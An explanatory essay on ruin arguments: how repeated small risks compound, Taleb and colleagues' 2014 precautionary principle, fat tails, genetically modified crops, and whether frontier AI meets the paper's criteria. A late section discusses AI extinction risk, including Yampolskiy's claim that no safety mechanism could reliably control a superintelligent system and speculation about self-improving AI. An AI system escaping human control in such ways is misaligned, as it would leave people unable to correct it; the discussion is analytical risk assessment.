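# Ruin arguments: why repeated small extinction risks compound toward certainty

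## What a ruin problem is and how small risks add up

A ruin argument is a case for refusing a small chance of irreversible disaster, because a risk that looks negligible on one occasion becomes large when people take it many times. Its proponents conclude that nobody should take the risk even once. The disaster is usually human extinction, and proponents have applied the argument to activities ranging from planting genetically modified crops to releasing new AI models. The mathematics comes from the study of gambling, where ruin means losing all one's money, and from insurance, where actuaries since 1903 have calculated the odds that a run of claims will bankrupt a company.

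A ruin problem is easiest to understand through gambling. A gambler who starts with 100 coins and loses 40 can win them back, but one who loses all 100 has nothing left to stake and must leave the table, however favourable the next bet would have been. Blaise Pascal put a problem of this kind to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a version the next year in which two players pass points back and forth until one has none.

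Probability theorists call a state like the empty purse an absorbing barrier, because a process can enter it but never leave. Ruin here means a loss that ends the process because recovery is impossible. Extinction fits this definition, since a population can grow back after losing nine tenths of its members but not after losing all of them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases a general rule of precaution on this difference.

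In Huygens's game, players lose their money gradually, and starting with more of it offers some protection. If two players bet a penny on each toss of a fair coin, a player with 8 pennies facing an opponent with 5 goes broke with probability 5/13, or about 38%. Against an opponent with 992 pennies, the same player goes broke 99.2% of the time. But if the same player wins 60% of the tosses, the chance of ever going broke is only 4%, even against a bank with unlimited funds.

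If the same player, still with 60% odds, stakes everything on each toss, the average fortune grows by a fifth with every toss and reaches 38 times the starting sum after 20 tosses. But that average comes entirely from the one player in about 27,000 who wins all 20 tosses and ends with a million times the starting sum, while everyone else is broke. Extinction risks resemble this second way of playing because one bad outcome is enough, it can come at any point, and earlier good luck gives no protection against it.

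### How the risk compounds

An exposure is one occasion on which people run the risk of ruin, such as a year, an experiment or the release of a new AI model. The per-exposure risk, written p, is the probability of ruin on one exposure, given survival so far. The cumulative risk is the probability that ruin happens at some point in a series of exposures.

Exposures are independent when the outcome of one neither affects the outcome of another nor gives any information about it. Throws of a die are independent, but meals from one basket of unidentified mushrooms are not. If the species is deadly, the first meal will probably show it, so a diner who is healthy the next morning has good reason to think the second meal safer than the first.

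Suppose that the exposures are independent and that p stays the same throughout. The cumulative risk then follows in four steps.

1. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. If p is 1%, that is 0.99.
2. Surviving two exposures means surviving the first and then the second, so the chances multiply: (1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)^2, or 0.9801.
3. Every further exposure multiplies the result by 1 − p again, so the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n.
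4. Ruin has either happened by then or it has not, and the two probabilities sum to 1. The cumulative risk is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1% per exposure, the cumulative risk is 9.6% after 10 exposures, 63.4% after 100 and 99.3% after 500.

The same calculation applies to anything that has to last, and *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies it to hard drives, species and civilizations. The paper also gives a more general form, in which the chance of surviving n years is the product of the chances of surviving each year, given survival up to that year. This product is correct even when the yearly chances differ or the years are not independent, because each factor already takes the past into account. When the yearly chance is constant and the years are independent, every factor is the same number, so the product is that number raised to the power n.

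The cumulative risk from repeated exposures is less than the sum of the individual risks. Two exposures at 1% each make a cumulative risk of 1.99%, slightly less than 2%, because the second threatens only those who survived the first. For n exposures with a risk of p each, the sum n times p is a good estimate while it is small, but it becomes a poor one as exposures accumulate. At 1% each, ten exposures have a sum of 10% and a true risk of 9.6%, while a hundred have a sum of 100% and a true risk of 63.4%.

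The table shows the cumulative risk after 100 exposures for four values of p, and how many exposures it takes for that risk to reach 50% and 99%.

| Per-exposure risk (p) | Cumulative risk after 100 exposures | Exposures to reach 50% | Exposures to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 6,932 | 46,050 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 69 | 459 |
| 2% | 86.7% | 35 | 228 |

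For small p, the figures in the 50% column are about 0.69/p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to one half and taking logarithms gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), where ln 2 is about 0.69 and the denominator is almost exactly p when p is small. At 2%, the approximation gives 34.7 exposures, while the exact solution is 34.3. Reaching a 99% chance of ruin takes about 4.6/p exposures.

Both figures vary inversely with p. Making every exposure ten times safer therefore allows ten times as many exposures before ruin becomes more likely than not. As long as p settles at a fixed level above zero, a lower level delays ruin but does not prevent it.

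The hazard rate is the natural measure of risk that accrues over time. It is the risk of ruin per unit of time, given survival so far, and it depends on both how dangerous each exposure is and how often exposures occur. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the world, a laboratory that runs it once a year creates a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, and the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 years. If the laboratory runs it every day, the hazard rate is 3.6% a year and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 19 years. A safety assessment of a single run would give the same result in both cases.

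Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argued that the chance of death or injury on a single car trip may be too low to persuade motorists to wear a seat belt, but that thinking about a lifetime of driving could. A 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, gives American figures: a chance of death of about 1 in 4 million per trip, about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about one person in 140 dying in a car accident.

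The figures are rough and do not quite agree, since applying the formula to the first two gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 80. On either number, a risk too small to notice on one trip becomes large enough over a lifetime to justify wearing a seat belt, though death is still far from certain. A driver would have to make about 2.8 million trips, or 55 lifetimes of driving, to face a 50% chance of death. How alarming a small risk should be depends on the number of repetitions as much as on p, and the total risk may stay fairly low if the repetitions stop early enough.

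### What certainty means here

The chance of surviving n exposures, (1 − p)^n, is above zero for any finite n. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, it falls to 1% after 46,050 exposures and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. Cumulative risk equals 1 only in the limit, over an endless series. In this sense, Eubanks puts the probability of surviving forever at exactly zero when the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 1. The result doesn't give a date for extinction. Strictly, the claim that repeated risk makes extinction "certain" applies only to an infinite future. For any finite period, the risk should be stated as a percentage for a given number of exposures.

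When p is constant, the risk from each exposure stays the same even as the cumulative probability of ruin rises. A civilization that has survived thousands of exposures is therefore not overdue for disaster. If 10,000 worlds each run a 1% risk repeatedly, the first exposure destroys about 100 of them and the second about 99. After a hundred exposures about 3,660 worlds are left, and the next exposure destroys about 37 of those, which is again 1%. A surviving world faces the same risk on its next exposure as it did on its first, and the same 63.4% risk over its next hundred.

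Cumulative risk is calculated from before the first exposure, and survivors have to calculate it afresh from where they are. Seen from the outset, ruin is more likely to come at the first exposure than at any other, because the first is the only one that all 10,000 worlds are sure to reach.

When p is unknown, surviving more exposures gives evidence that it is low, but this evidence builds up slowly. The chance of surviving 100 exposures is 99% if p is 1 in 10,000 and 37% if p is 1%. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely would, after 100 safe exposures, favour the lower one by less than three to one, even though the values differ a hundredfold. If p is 1%, ruin is more likely than not within the next 69 exposures.

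### From a cumulative figure back to a single exposure

Published estimates of extinction risk often cover a long period, such as a century, while decisions concern a single year or a single act. The formula for cumulative risk can be rearranged to give the risk per exposure. If C is the cumulative risk over n exposures, the per-exposure risk is p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). A 10% risk over a century corresponds to 0.105% a year, close to the 0.1% found by dividing by 100. Division is much less accurate when the cumulative risk is high. A 99% risk over a century corresponds to 4.5% a year, but division gives 0.99%.

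The same formula also gives the maximum risk per exposure for a chosen limit on cumulative risk. For example, a limit of 1% over a thousand exposures allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for each exposure.

An enormous change in risk can look trivial when it is stated as a change in cumulative risk rather than risk per century. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes an example from Nick Bostrom, who imagined humanity living on Earth for another billion years and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. That is a reduction in cumulative risk over ten million centuries, so after it humanity must have at least a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all.

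If the risk is the same every century, that requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad puts it at 1.6). Thorstad notes that many effective altruists put the current risk above 10%. For them, the millionth of a percentage point would mean cutting the risk in each century by a factor of more than fifty thousand. Over a long enough series of exposures, even a slim chance of survival requires the risk per exposure to be close to zero.

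A converted figure is the constant risk that would have produced the same total, and it may not match the actual risk in any period. Suppose the first of ten centuries carries a 50% risk of extinction and the other nine carry 0.1% each. The cumulative risk is 50.4%, which converts to 6.8% per century, far too low for the first century and far too high for the rest. A reader of Thorstad's raised this problem, preferring to think of a short dangerous period followed by a long safe one. Thorstad replied that a constant rate is a reasonable average if risk varies little between centuries and a bad one if it varies a lot. This matters for ruin arguments because applying an average like 6.8% to the distant future predicts near-certain extinction, whereas in the example anyone who survives the first century is fairly safe for a long time.

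### The argument in numbered form

With these definitions in place, the ruin argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Each exposure carries a non-zero risk of ruin.
2. That risk does not fall away as the exposures go on.
3. The exposures are independent and continue without end.
4. Ruin outweighs any benefit.
5. A reason good enough for accepting one exposure is good enough for accepting the next.

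Therefore, people should accept no exposure at all.

The premises about risk (1 to 3) imply that whoever accepts every exposure in the series meets ruin with probability 1. This is a theorem, but people can dispute whether a given real-world danger satisfies its conditions. Risks that shrink fast enough, for instance, leave a lasting chance of survival. No human activity goes on "without end", but most uses of the argument only require a series that is long compared with 1/p. A lifetime of car trips is not long enough, while a daily experiment with a 1 in 10,000 risk would be within decades.

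The theorem is a reason not to keep taking small risks of ruin, but it does not by itself show that taking any one of them is wrong. A 1 in 10,000 risk is still 1 in 10,000 however many others might follow it. A person could take three such risks, enjoy any benefits and then stop, with a cumulative risk of about 0.03%.

Premise 5 is meant to rule this out. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, defends the premise by arguing that people who put off stopping today will have equally good reasons to put it off tomorrow, so they have to stop now. If that is right, accepting the first exposure amounts to accepting the whole series, along with its near-certainty of ruin.

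The claim that ruin outweighs any benefit has a weaker and a stronger version, and which one is meant affects how much the rest of the argument matters. The weaker version, which few people would dispute, is that near-certain ruin at the end of a long series of risks outweighs any benefit. The LessWrong essay illustrates this with a hundred rounds of Russian roulette at a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving to collect the full prize is about 1 in 83 million, and even a billion dollars a round would not tempt anyone who had calculated those odds.

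In the strong version, ruin is infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues hold, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite gain. But then compounding adds nothing to the argument, because the infinite loss already rules out a single exposure, whether the risk is one in a trillion or 1%. Repetition matters only to someone who thinks extinction is a very great but finite loss. For that person, a single small risk might be worth taking, and the case against it depends on all five premises together.

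*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), applies this reasoning to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. A developer who accepts a 2% risk of extinction from OpenAI's GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival's model, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The estimates used in such calculations became widely known in September 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

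## The precautionary principle of Taleb and his co-authors

The ruin argument is known mainly through a 2014 paper by five authors. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about probability, Rupert Read is a philosopher, Raphael Douady is a mathematician, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam study complex systems. They wanted to make the precautionary principle more precise.

Governments had long accepted some version of that principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Taleb and colleagues quote, states agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Critics complained that regulators could stretch such wording to block almost any innovation, and Taleb partly agreed. He told the podcast host Ferriss (2023) that people had been invoking the principle "for nothing", and mocked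 European officials for regulating the energy use of vacuum cleaners while failing to think of a pandemic.

The 2014 paper's version is much narrower than the Rio wording, but also much stricter. It applies only to harm that is both systemic (able to spread through a whole connected system) and irreversible, as human extinction would be. Anyone who proposes an action that risks such harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe before going ahead, and opponents do not have to show that it is dangerous. For other risks, decision-makers should weigh costs and benefits as usual. Taleb and colleagues think there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but smoking could never cause human extinction, so precaution was only one consideration among several.

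Taleb explains the burden of proof with an airline that admits to being unsure of its pilot's skills. A sensible passenger would change planes without asking for proof that the pilot is bad. The example depends on another plane being available, and Read makes this condition explicit in the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, an account of Read's work on the principle. Those who propose an action must show that its risk of ruin is zero, provided that some alternative avoids that risk. Without this condition, the principle could forbid every option, because sometimes both acting and not acting carry a risk of ruin.

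### Two arguments for refusing the risk

Taleb and colleagues give two reasons for treating ruin differently from other harm, and readers often conflate them. One is that repeated risks compound, from which they infer that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. They give half a sentence to the objection that someone could take the risk once and then stop, replying that if one such risk is reasonable, so is the next.

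The other reason is that the harm from ruin is infinite. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. A flood that leaves a town empty for ten years does a finite amount of harm, but extinction lasts forever, so its total harm is infinite. Their second argument for infinite harm is that losing all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, because it also destroys the future, and so the harm grows without limit as the share destroyed approaches 100%.

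The two arguments give different advice.

| | Compounding | Infinite cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the argument needs | A long series of exposures | A loss that no finite gain can offset |
| Effect of making each exposure 1,000 times safer | Ruin takes about 1,000 times as many exposures | None |
| Verdict on a tiny risk run once and never again | Possibly acceptable | Forbidden |

The University of East Anglia's account shows how easily the argument from compounding merges with the argument from the value of the lost future. It begins with the claim that allowing ruinous risks "sometimes" guarantees destruction in the long run, then adds that the value of the lost future outweighs the gains from taking those risks.

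### Thin and fat tails

Taleb and colleagues use the statistics of extreme events to identify which activities carry a risk of ruin, since neither argument does so. The tail of a distribution holds its rare, extreme values. In a fat-tailed distribution, a single case can outweigh all the others together, while in a thin-tailed one no single case has much effect on the total.

Wealth has a fat tail, unlike body weight, which has a thin one. One person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, but no one weighs as much as ten average adults. Taleb asked Ferriss to imagine a thousand people on a scale and then to add the heaviest person on the planet, who would make up about 0.3% of the total weight. If they added the richest person instead, the combined wealth of the other thousand would be negligible by comparison.

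He also asked Ferriss to imagine returning from Mars to hear that a billion people had died. Ebola would be a more likely cause than car accidents, which are common but never kill a billion people at once. If the news were only that a man called Joe Smith had died, a car accident would be the more likely cause.

An appendix to the 2014 paper places the border between the two kinds at what mathematicians call subexponential distributions. Take two independent losses, X₁ and X₂, from the same distribution. If the distribution is subexponential, then as the amount x grows,

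P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2.

When two fat-tailed losses together exceed some enormous sum, one of them almost certainly exceeds it alone. For example, if two strangers have a combined fortune of 100 billion dollars, one is probably a tycoon and the other an ordinary person. Weight is not fat-tailed, so two strangers who together weigh 300 kilograms are probably both heavy.

Fat tails often come from interdependence. Suppose that each of a thousand villages has a 1% chance of losing its potato harvest each year. If the villages are independent, about ten harvests fail in a typical year, the chance that thirty or more fail is below one in a million, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10^2000. Now suppose that every village plants the same variety and a single blight can kill it everywhere, so that each year either every harvest fails or none does. The average is still ten failures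 a year, but the chance of losing every harvest has risen to 1 in 100.

Taleb and colleagues use the nineteenth-century potato famine to illustrate this danger, and they interpret the 2008 financial crash similarly. Banks had become so interdependent that trouble in one place could bring down many, but anyone who judged risk by past data would have missed this because the period since the 1980s had been calm.

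Contagion has the same effect. Early in the Covid pandemic, when fewer than a thousand Americans had died of it, some commentators pointed out that more people drown in swimming pools every year. Taleb answered that his catching Covid would raise his neighbour's risk, whereas his drowning would not.

### What fat tails add

Risk compounds over repeated exposures with or without a fat tail. The formula for cumulative risk contains only the per-exposure risk p and the number of exposures, so it applies even to Russian roulette, where the distribution of outcomes has no tail. The shape of the tail matters because it helps determine how large p is.

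Suppose that losses follow a bell curve and that ruin lies 20 standard deviations beyond the average. The chance of ruin on one exposure is then about 3 in 10^89. Over an endless series this still compounds to certainty, but someone who took the risk every second for the age of the universe would have practically no chance of ruin. If losses instead follow a power law, a common fat-tailed distribution, with an exponent of 2, and ruin lies at a hundred times the smallest loss, the chance on one exposure is 1 in 10,000. Ruin then becomes a serious danger within a few thousand exposures.

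Fat tails also make a good safety record less reassuring. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in each observation has about a three in four chance of not appearing in thirty observations. Its absence hardly distorts the average if the tail is thin, but the missing event may account for most of the harm if the tail is fat. Taleb told Walker, in *Meditations on Extremistan*, that for this reason the true average toll of war is about three times what the historical record suggests.

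Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about climate models is a reason for more caution, although opponents of climate policy often cite it as a reason not to act. Doubting a model means accepting a wider range of outcomes around its forecast, which makes ruin more likely. The wider range also makes very good outcomes more likely, but anyone who has already been ruined can't benefit from them.

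The doubt matters more when the distribution of losses has a fat tail. In the bell-curve example, doubling the spread raises the chance of ruin enormously, from about 3 in 10^89 to about 8 in 10^24, but the risk remains negligible. In the power-law example, doubling the scale of losses raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. The reasoning assumes that the central forecast is safe. If a model predicts disaster, doubting it makes survival look more likely.

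Taleb and colleagues use a table to sort risks into four quadrants by the shape of the tail and how far the harm can spread, and they apply their precautionary principle to only one quadrant.

| | Harm stays local | Harm is systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

A speculator who can lose a fortune in an afternoon faces a fat-tailed risk, but the precautionary principle doesn't apply as long as nobody else is bankrupted.

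### How the principle sorts cases

Genetically modified crops were the paper's main target. Taleb and colleagues place them in the precautionary quadrant because modified plants can cross with wild ones, after which nobody can separate the two, and because farmers plant them on a vast scale. In 2014, modified crops made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States. Taleb and his co-authors reject the comparison with traditional breeding because breeders changed plants slowly and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it spread. A company, however, can move a gene from a fish into a tomato and sell the result worldwide within a few years.

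Supporters of these crops answer that refusing them also does harm, since they could relieve hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare growing the crops for that reason to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point to safer remedies. The United States was burning over 40% of its corn crop as ethanol, enough by their figures to feed two thirds of a billion people. As with the airline pilot, the refusal is easier to defend because an alternative exists.

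Taleb and his co-authors leave small-scale nuclear power outside the principle. An accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the danger thoroughly and the damage stays in one region. Scale matters because harm often grows faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre, and Taleb would likewise prefer many small reactors to one huge one. For nuclear power in large quantities, they would invoke the principle. Taleb disclosed in the paper that an American nuclear industry body had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011.

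Taleb and his co-author Read appear to disagree about nuclear power. Scott Patterson, a journalist who wrote a book about Taleb and his circle, said in the Ferriss interview that Read had told him he disputed the paper's treatment of it. Taleb defended that treatment in the same interview, using the rule of thumb that a danger has a thin tail if people can insure against it or split it into many separate units.

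Vaccines and antibiotics also fall outside the principle because a bad reaction in one patient does not spread to the next, although Taleb and his co-authors exempt antibiotics only while their use remains limited. Taleb was slower to accept the Covid vaccines than this suggests. He told Ferriss that he wanted to wait at first, then weighed the vaccine against a pandemic that worried him more, and was finally reassured by the billion doses already given. He reasoned that if the vaccine caused some slow disease, a few early cases should have appeared among so many people.

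Taleb and colleagues exempt natural variation from the precautionary principle. They put its risk of ending all life at practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. At one trillion a day, that is about 10^24 trials. If each had carried a 3 in 10^24 chance of ending all life, the chance of life surviving this long would have been only 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. This inference is weaker than it looks, because observers can exist only where life has survived, and they would see an unbroken record whatever the odds were. Even without that problem, the argument only limits the risk to about one in a billion per year.

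Taleb and his co-authors therefore accept some risks that nobody has shown to be exactly zero. They apply a de minimis threshold, a probability so small that a decision-maker may treat it as zero, but they never specify its level. They come closest when they remark that a chance of 10^-30 in a thin-tailed domain is not worrying. This fits the compounding argument, since a risk of that size would remain negligible even when accumulated over the lifetime of the Sun. It is harder to reconcile with infinite cost, because the expected cost is still infinite when the probability is 10^-30.

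### The dispute over crops

Sceptics objected more to the biology than to the mathematics. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing on the sceptics' society website The NESS (2014), called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. Debunking Denialism's *Choking the Black Swan* (2014), a response to an earlier draft, objected that genetic modification of crops dated from the 1980s and that hundreds of studies had shown it to be safe.

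Taleb and Read think the record of harmless cultivation is far too short. In the University of East Anglia's account, ten years of it is a drop in the ocean compared with the timescales of nature. The arithmetic partly supports them. If a crop carried a 5% chance of ruin every year, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten harvests passing without incident. But biologists do not rely on harvests alone. They also study how the body digests a new protein and how far pollen travels. Such studies provide evidence about whether a harmful mechanism exists, and they can lower the estimate of risk much faster than waiting does.

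The crop case assumes, without showing, that a harm that spreads could cause ruin. Taleb and his colleagues argue that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from the connections in a system, without knowing what the harm would be. Those connections would show that a harm could spread if there were one, but not that a harm capable of destroying humanity exists. If spread were enough, the principle would also apply to a popular programming language. A blight that killed one variety of corn everywhere could cause a terrible famine, but the survivors could plant something else, and Taleb and his colleagues don't count a loss as ruin if people recover from it.

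Taleb and his colleagues respond to the complaint that they are not biologists. Nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter, they write, because carpentry does not help anyone understand a long series of bets. They argue that expertise in genetics likewise does not settle questions about extreme risk. They add that medical experts have a poor record of foreseeing harm, citing thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, but concede that most such disasters were local.

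The comparison is fair where the problem concerns long series of bets. But a probabilist can work out the odds at roulette only because somebody has described the wheel. Biologists know more than probabilists about the equivalent of the wheel's construction here, which is whether a modified plant could start a chain of events that ends in human extinction. Taleb and his co-authors would reply, correctly, that biologists don't know all of it either, which is why they want the burden of proof to fall on the company selling the seed.

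The statistician Andrew Gelman took a middle position on his blog in 2015. He agreed that it makes sense to treat a global risk from modified crops differently from individual risks such as cancer from power lines. He also passed on an objection from Jon Baron, who regards the precautionary principle as a case of omission bias because it ignores potential benefits. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. According to Gelman, Taleb answers that the benefits are bounded while the harm can be infinite. This defence of the crop case relies on infinite harm and doesn't use the compounding argument.

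Taleb accepted that a billion vaccine doses would have revealed a hidden danger, and supporters of modified crops can make a similar argument against him from the very large number of people who have eaten them. That argument would apply only to the danger to health, since each person who eats the crops is a separate trial. The ecological danger cannot be tested in the same way because there is only one biosphere.

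### Whether frontier AI meets the criteria

The 2014 paper does not discuss AI, but its criteria are general enough to apply to frontier models.

AI easily meets the condition that harm could spread. A developer can copy a model to any suitable data centre, and millions of people may use the same one, so a flaw can affect every copy at once, as a blight can affect a whole field of identical plants.

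There is less evidence on whether the harms from AI are fat-tailed, because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate a distribution. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems show the cascading effects that can lead to extreme risks. Taleb told Walker that, in doubtful cases, people should assume a fat tail unless they know of something that rules it out, as biology rules out a human five kilometres tall. Nobody has named a comparable limit on the harm AI could do, so Taleb's rule would treat that harm as fat-tailed.

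Taleb and his co-authors also distrust anything that engineers design from the top down and release at scale. Frontier models only partly fit this description. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity, told the writer Yascha Mounk in an interview that developers grow modern AI more than they build it. Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code and repair it, he said, but they cannot do this with modern AI. In that respect AI resembles an organism more than an engineered structure, yet it lacks what Taleb and his co-authors admire in evolution, which is that a bad variant usually dies out locally before it can spread. A developer might answer that AI companies improve their models in steps and learn from each release. Taleb and his co-authors praise the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps for growing in roughly that way.

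If Soares is right about debugging, no developer can currently establish with near-certainty that a very capable model is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* argues that such uncertainty is not grounds for optimism. It criticises a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution for concluding that things will be fine because nobody can foresee the effects of AI, any more than people foresaw those of fire or the printing press. Taleb and colleagues reject the same inference about the climate.

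Irreversible ruin is the condition in dispute. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. For AI extinction, the value exposed is clear enough, since it includes every future human life. But the hazard is usually given only as "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague for such a serious claim. Critics of the crop case could make much the same complaint about its hazard.

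People who fear AI, however, describe a pathway. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling a system smarter than all humans combined would require a safety mechanism that never failed, even when hackers or malicious users attacked it. He does not believe complex software can ever be that reliable, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence because he thinks a pause would not be enough. This is more specific than anything in the crop case, where the final disaster is not described at all. But it is an argument against future systems, and it gives less reason to apply the principle to a model that is nowhere near that capable.

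Many researchers doubt the pathway. In Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI is unlikely to pose an existential risk. That may not be enough to justify ignoring the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) sets out a rule that engineers already follow: the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Under this rule, a sceptic would have to show that extinction from AI is extremely improbable. The rule also avoids Novella's complaint about absolutism, since its threshold for extinction is very low but not impossible to meet.

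Frontier AI therefore fits the 2014 criteria at least as well as genetically modified crops do. Anyone who accepts the paper's verdict on crops needs a special reason to exempt AI. If they reject the verdict because they see no way for crops to cause ruin, they still have to decide whether the pathway Yampolskiy describes for AI is credible.

### What Taleb and Read have said about AI

Taleb exempted AI from the precautionary principle in an interview that Joseph Noel Walker's podcast released in September 2024. He said that he saw no reason to stop AI and that humanity had bigger problems. He argued that robots could not climb stairs, although some already could, and that people could always switch off the computer. He found it strange that people who had missed the danger of genetically modified crops were now obsessed with AI.

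Walker pressed Taleb on a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then repeatedly improves itself. "Okay, then let's see if it can do that," Taleb replied. He said that if it could, that would be the time to worry and impose constraints, because nobody can constrain research in advance.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which argues that evidence of ruin always comes too late to act on. Taleb's best defence is a distinction between research and release. He told Walker that he opposes planting modified crops in nature but has no objection to studying genetic modification in a laboratory. A seed that stays in the laboratory harms nobody outside it, but research on an AI that improves itself could produce the danger before anyone had decided to release anything.

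A passage in Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* also counts against waiting for a demonstration. Taleb observed that a Stone Age planner who could foresee the wheel would already know what a wheel looks like, and so would be well on the way to building one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, discusses this alongside the view of the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls self-improving AI pure speculation because nobody can specify the operations it would perform. If Taleb was right, people can never give such a specification for a future invention, so their failure to give one is poor evidence that the invention will not arrive.

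Taleb has since warned about AI's financial risks. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg that the rally in AI shares was fragile and that software companies might go bankrupt. This advice to investors does not show that he has changed his mind about extinction.

Read is much more worried about AI than Taleb, though not about superintelligence. In the abstract of an undated talk, *What is to be done?*, he strongly doubts that anyone will create a genuinely superintelligent machine, and he denies that present systems deserve to be called intelligent. He thinks their lack of intelligence makes them immensely dangerous. "Stupid AI" could quite easily destroy or greatly diminish humanity, he argues, by worsening other threats, such as disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology. He describes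 a world that leaves AI largely unregulated as insane.

Taleb and Read disagree about whether AI could cause systemic harm. Taleb considers machines that act on their own and sees no way for them to cause it. Read thinks the harm could come through the weapons, markets and media that people have already connected to AI, where switching off a single computer would not help. Their remarks don't show what Douady, Norman or Bar-Yam think about AI.

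## When repeated risk does not lead to certain ruin

Repeated risk makes ruin certain only if the risk persists. If each exposure is sufficiently safer than the one before, people can take risks forever and still have a good chance of never being ruined. The ruin argument excludes this case by assuming that the risk persists. There is an exact mathematical test for whether a risk falls fast enough to avoid certain ruin.

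If the risks on successive exposures are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, each below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The proof starts with the case where the sum is infinite. The chance of surviving the first n exposures is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For any probability p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p). At p = 1%, for instance, the two values are 0.99 and 0.99005. Multiplying these inequalities together shows that the chance of surviving n exposures is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). As the sum grows without limit, this bound shrinks to zero, and so does the chance of survival.

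Now suppose the sum is finite. Then after some number N of exposures, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. Cumulative risk never exceeds the sum of the individual risks, so anyone who survives the first N exposures has at least an even chance of surviving the rest. The chance of surviving the first N is a product of N numbers above zero, so it is above zero. The chance of surviving forever is at least half of that, so it is above zero as well.

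Both halves of the proof hold even if the exposures are not independent, because each p is the risk given survival so far. The table shows the test's results for a constant risk and three falling ones, all of which start at 1%.

| Risk on successive exposures | Sum of the risks | Cumulative risk after 100 exposures | Cumulative risk forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Infinite | 63.4% | 100% |
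| Halves each time | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the exposure's number | Infinite | 5.1% | 100% |

The risks in the last row shrink towards zero, but so slowly that ruin is still certain in the end. The fractions 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four fractions from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight from 1/9 to 1/16, and so on, so the total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any limit. However, ruin takes about 7 × 10^29 exposures to become more likely than not. With one exposure every second since the Big Bang, the cumulative risk would have reached only 34%.

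Suppose one risk is 1% divided by the exposure's number, and another starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each exposure. Only the first makes ruin certain in the long run, yet it is the safer of the two for roughly the first 12,600 exposures. Knowing that ruin is eventually certain is therefore of very little help in judging the danger over any period people might plan for.

Eubanks measures a falling risk by its "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would give the same total risk as the falling risk does over all future years. A risk that halves every year equals about two years at the starting level, and one that falls by a tenth each year equals about ten.

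The sum is also finite when the exposures eventually stop. A patient who needs three operations to recover, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 27.1% chance of dying in surgery, and that chance does not grow once the operations are over. The exposures must stop completely or keep getting safer, because a fixed risk repeated indefinitely, however small, makes the sum infinite.

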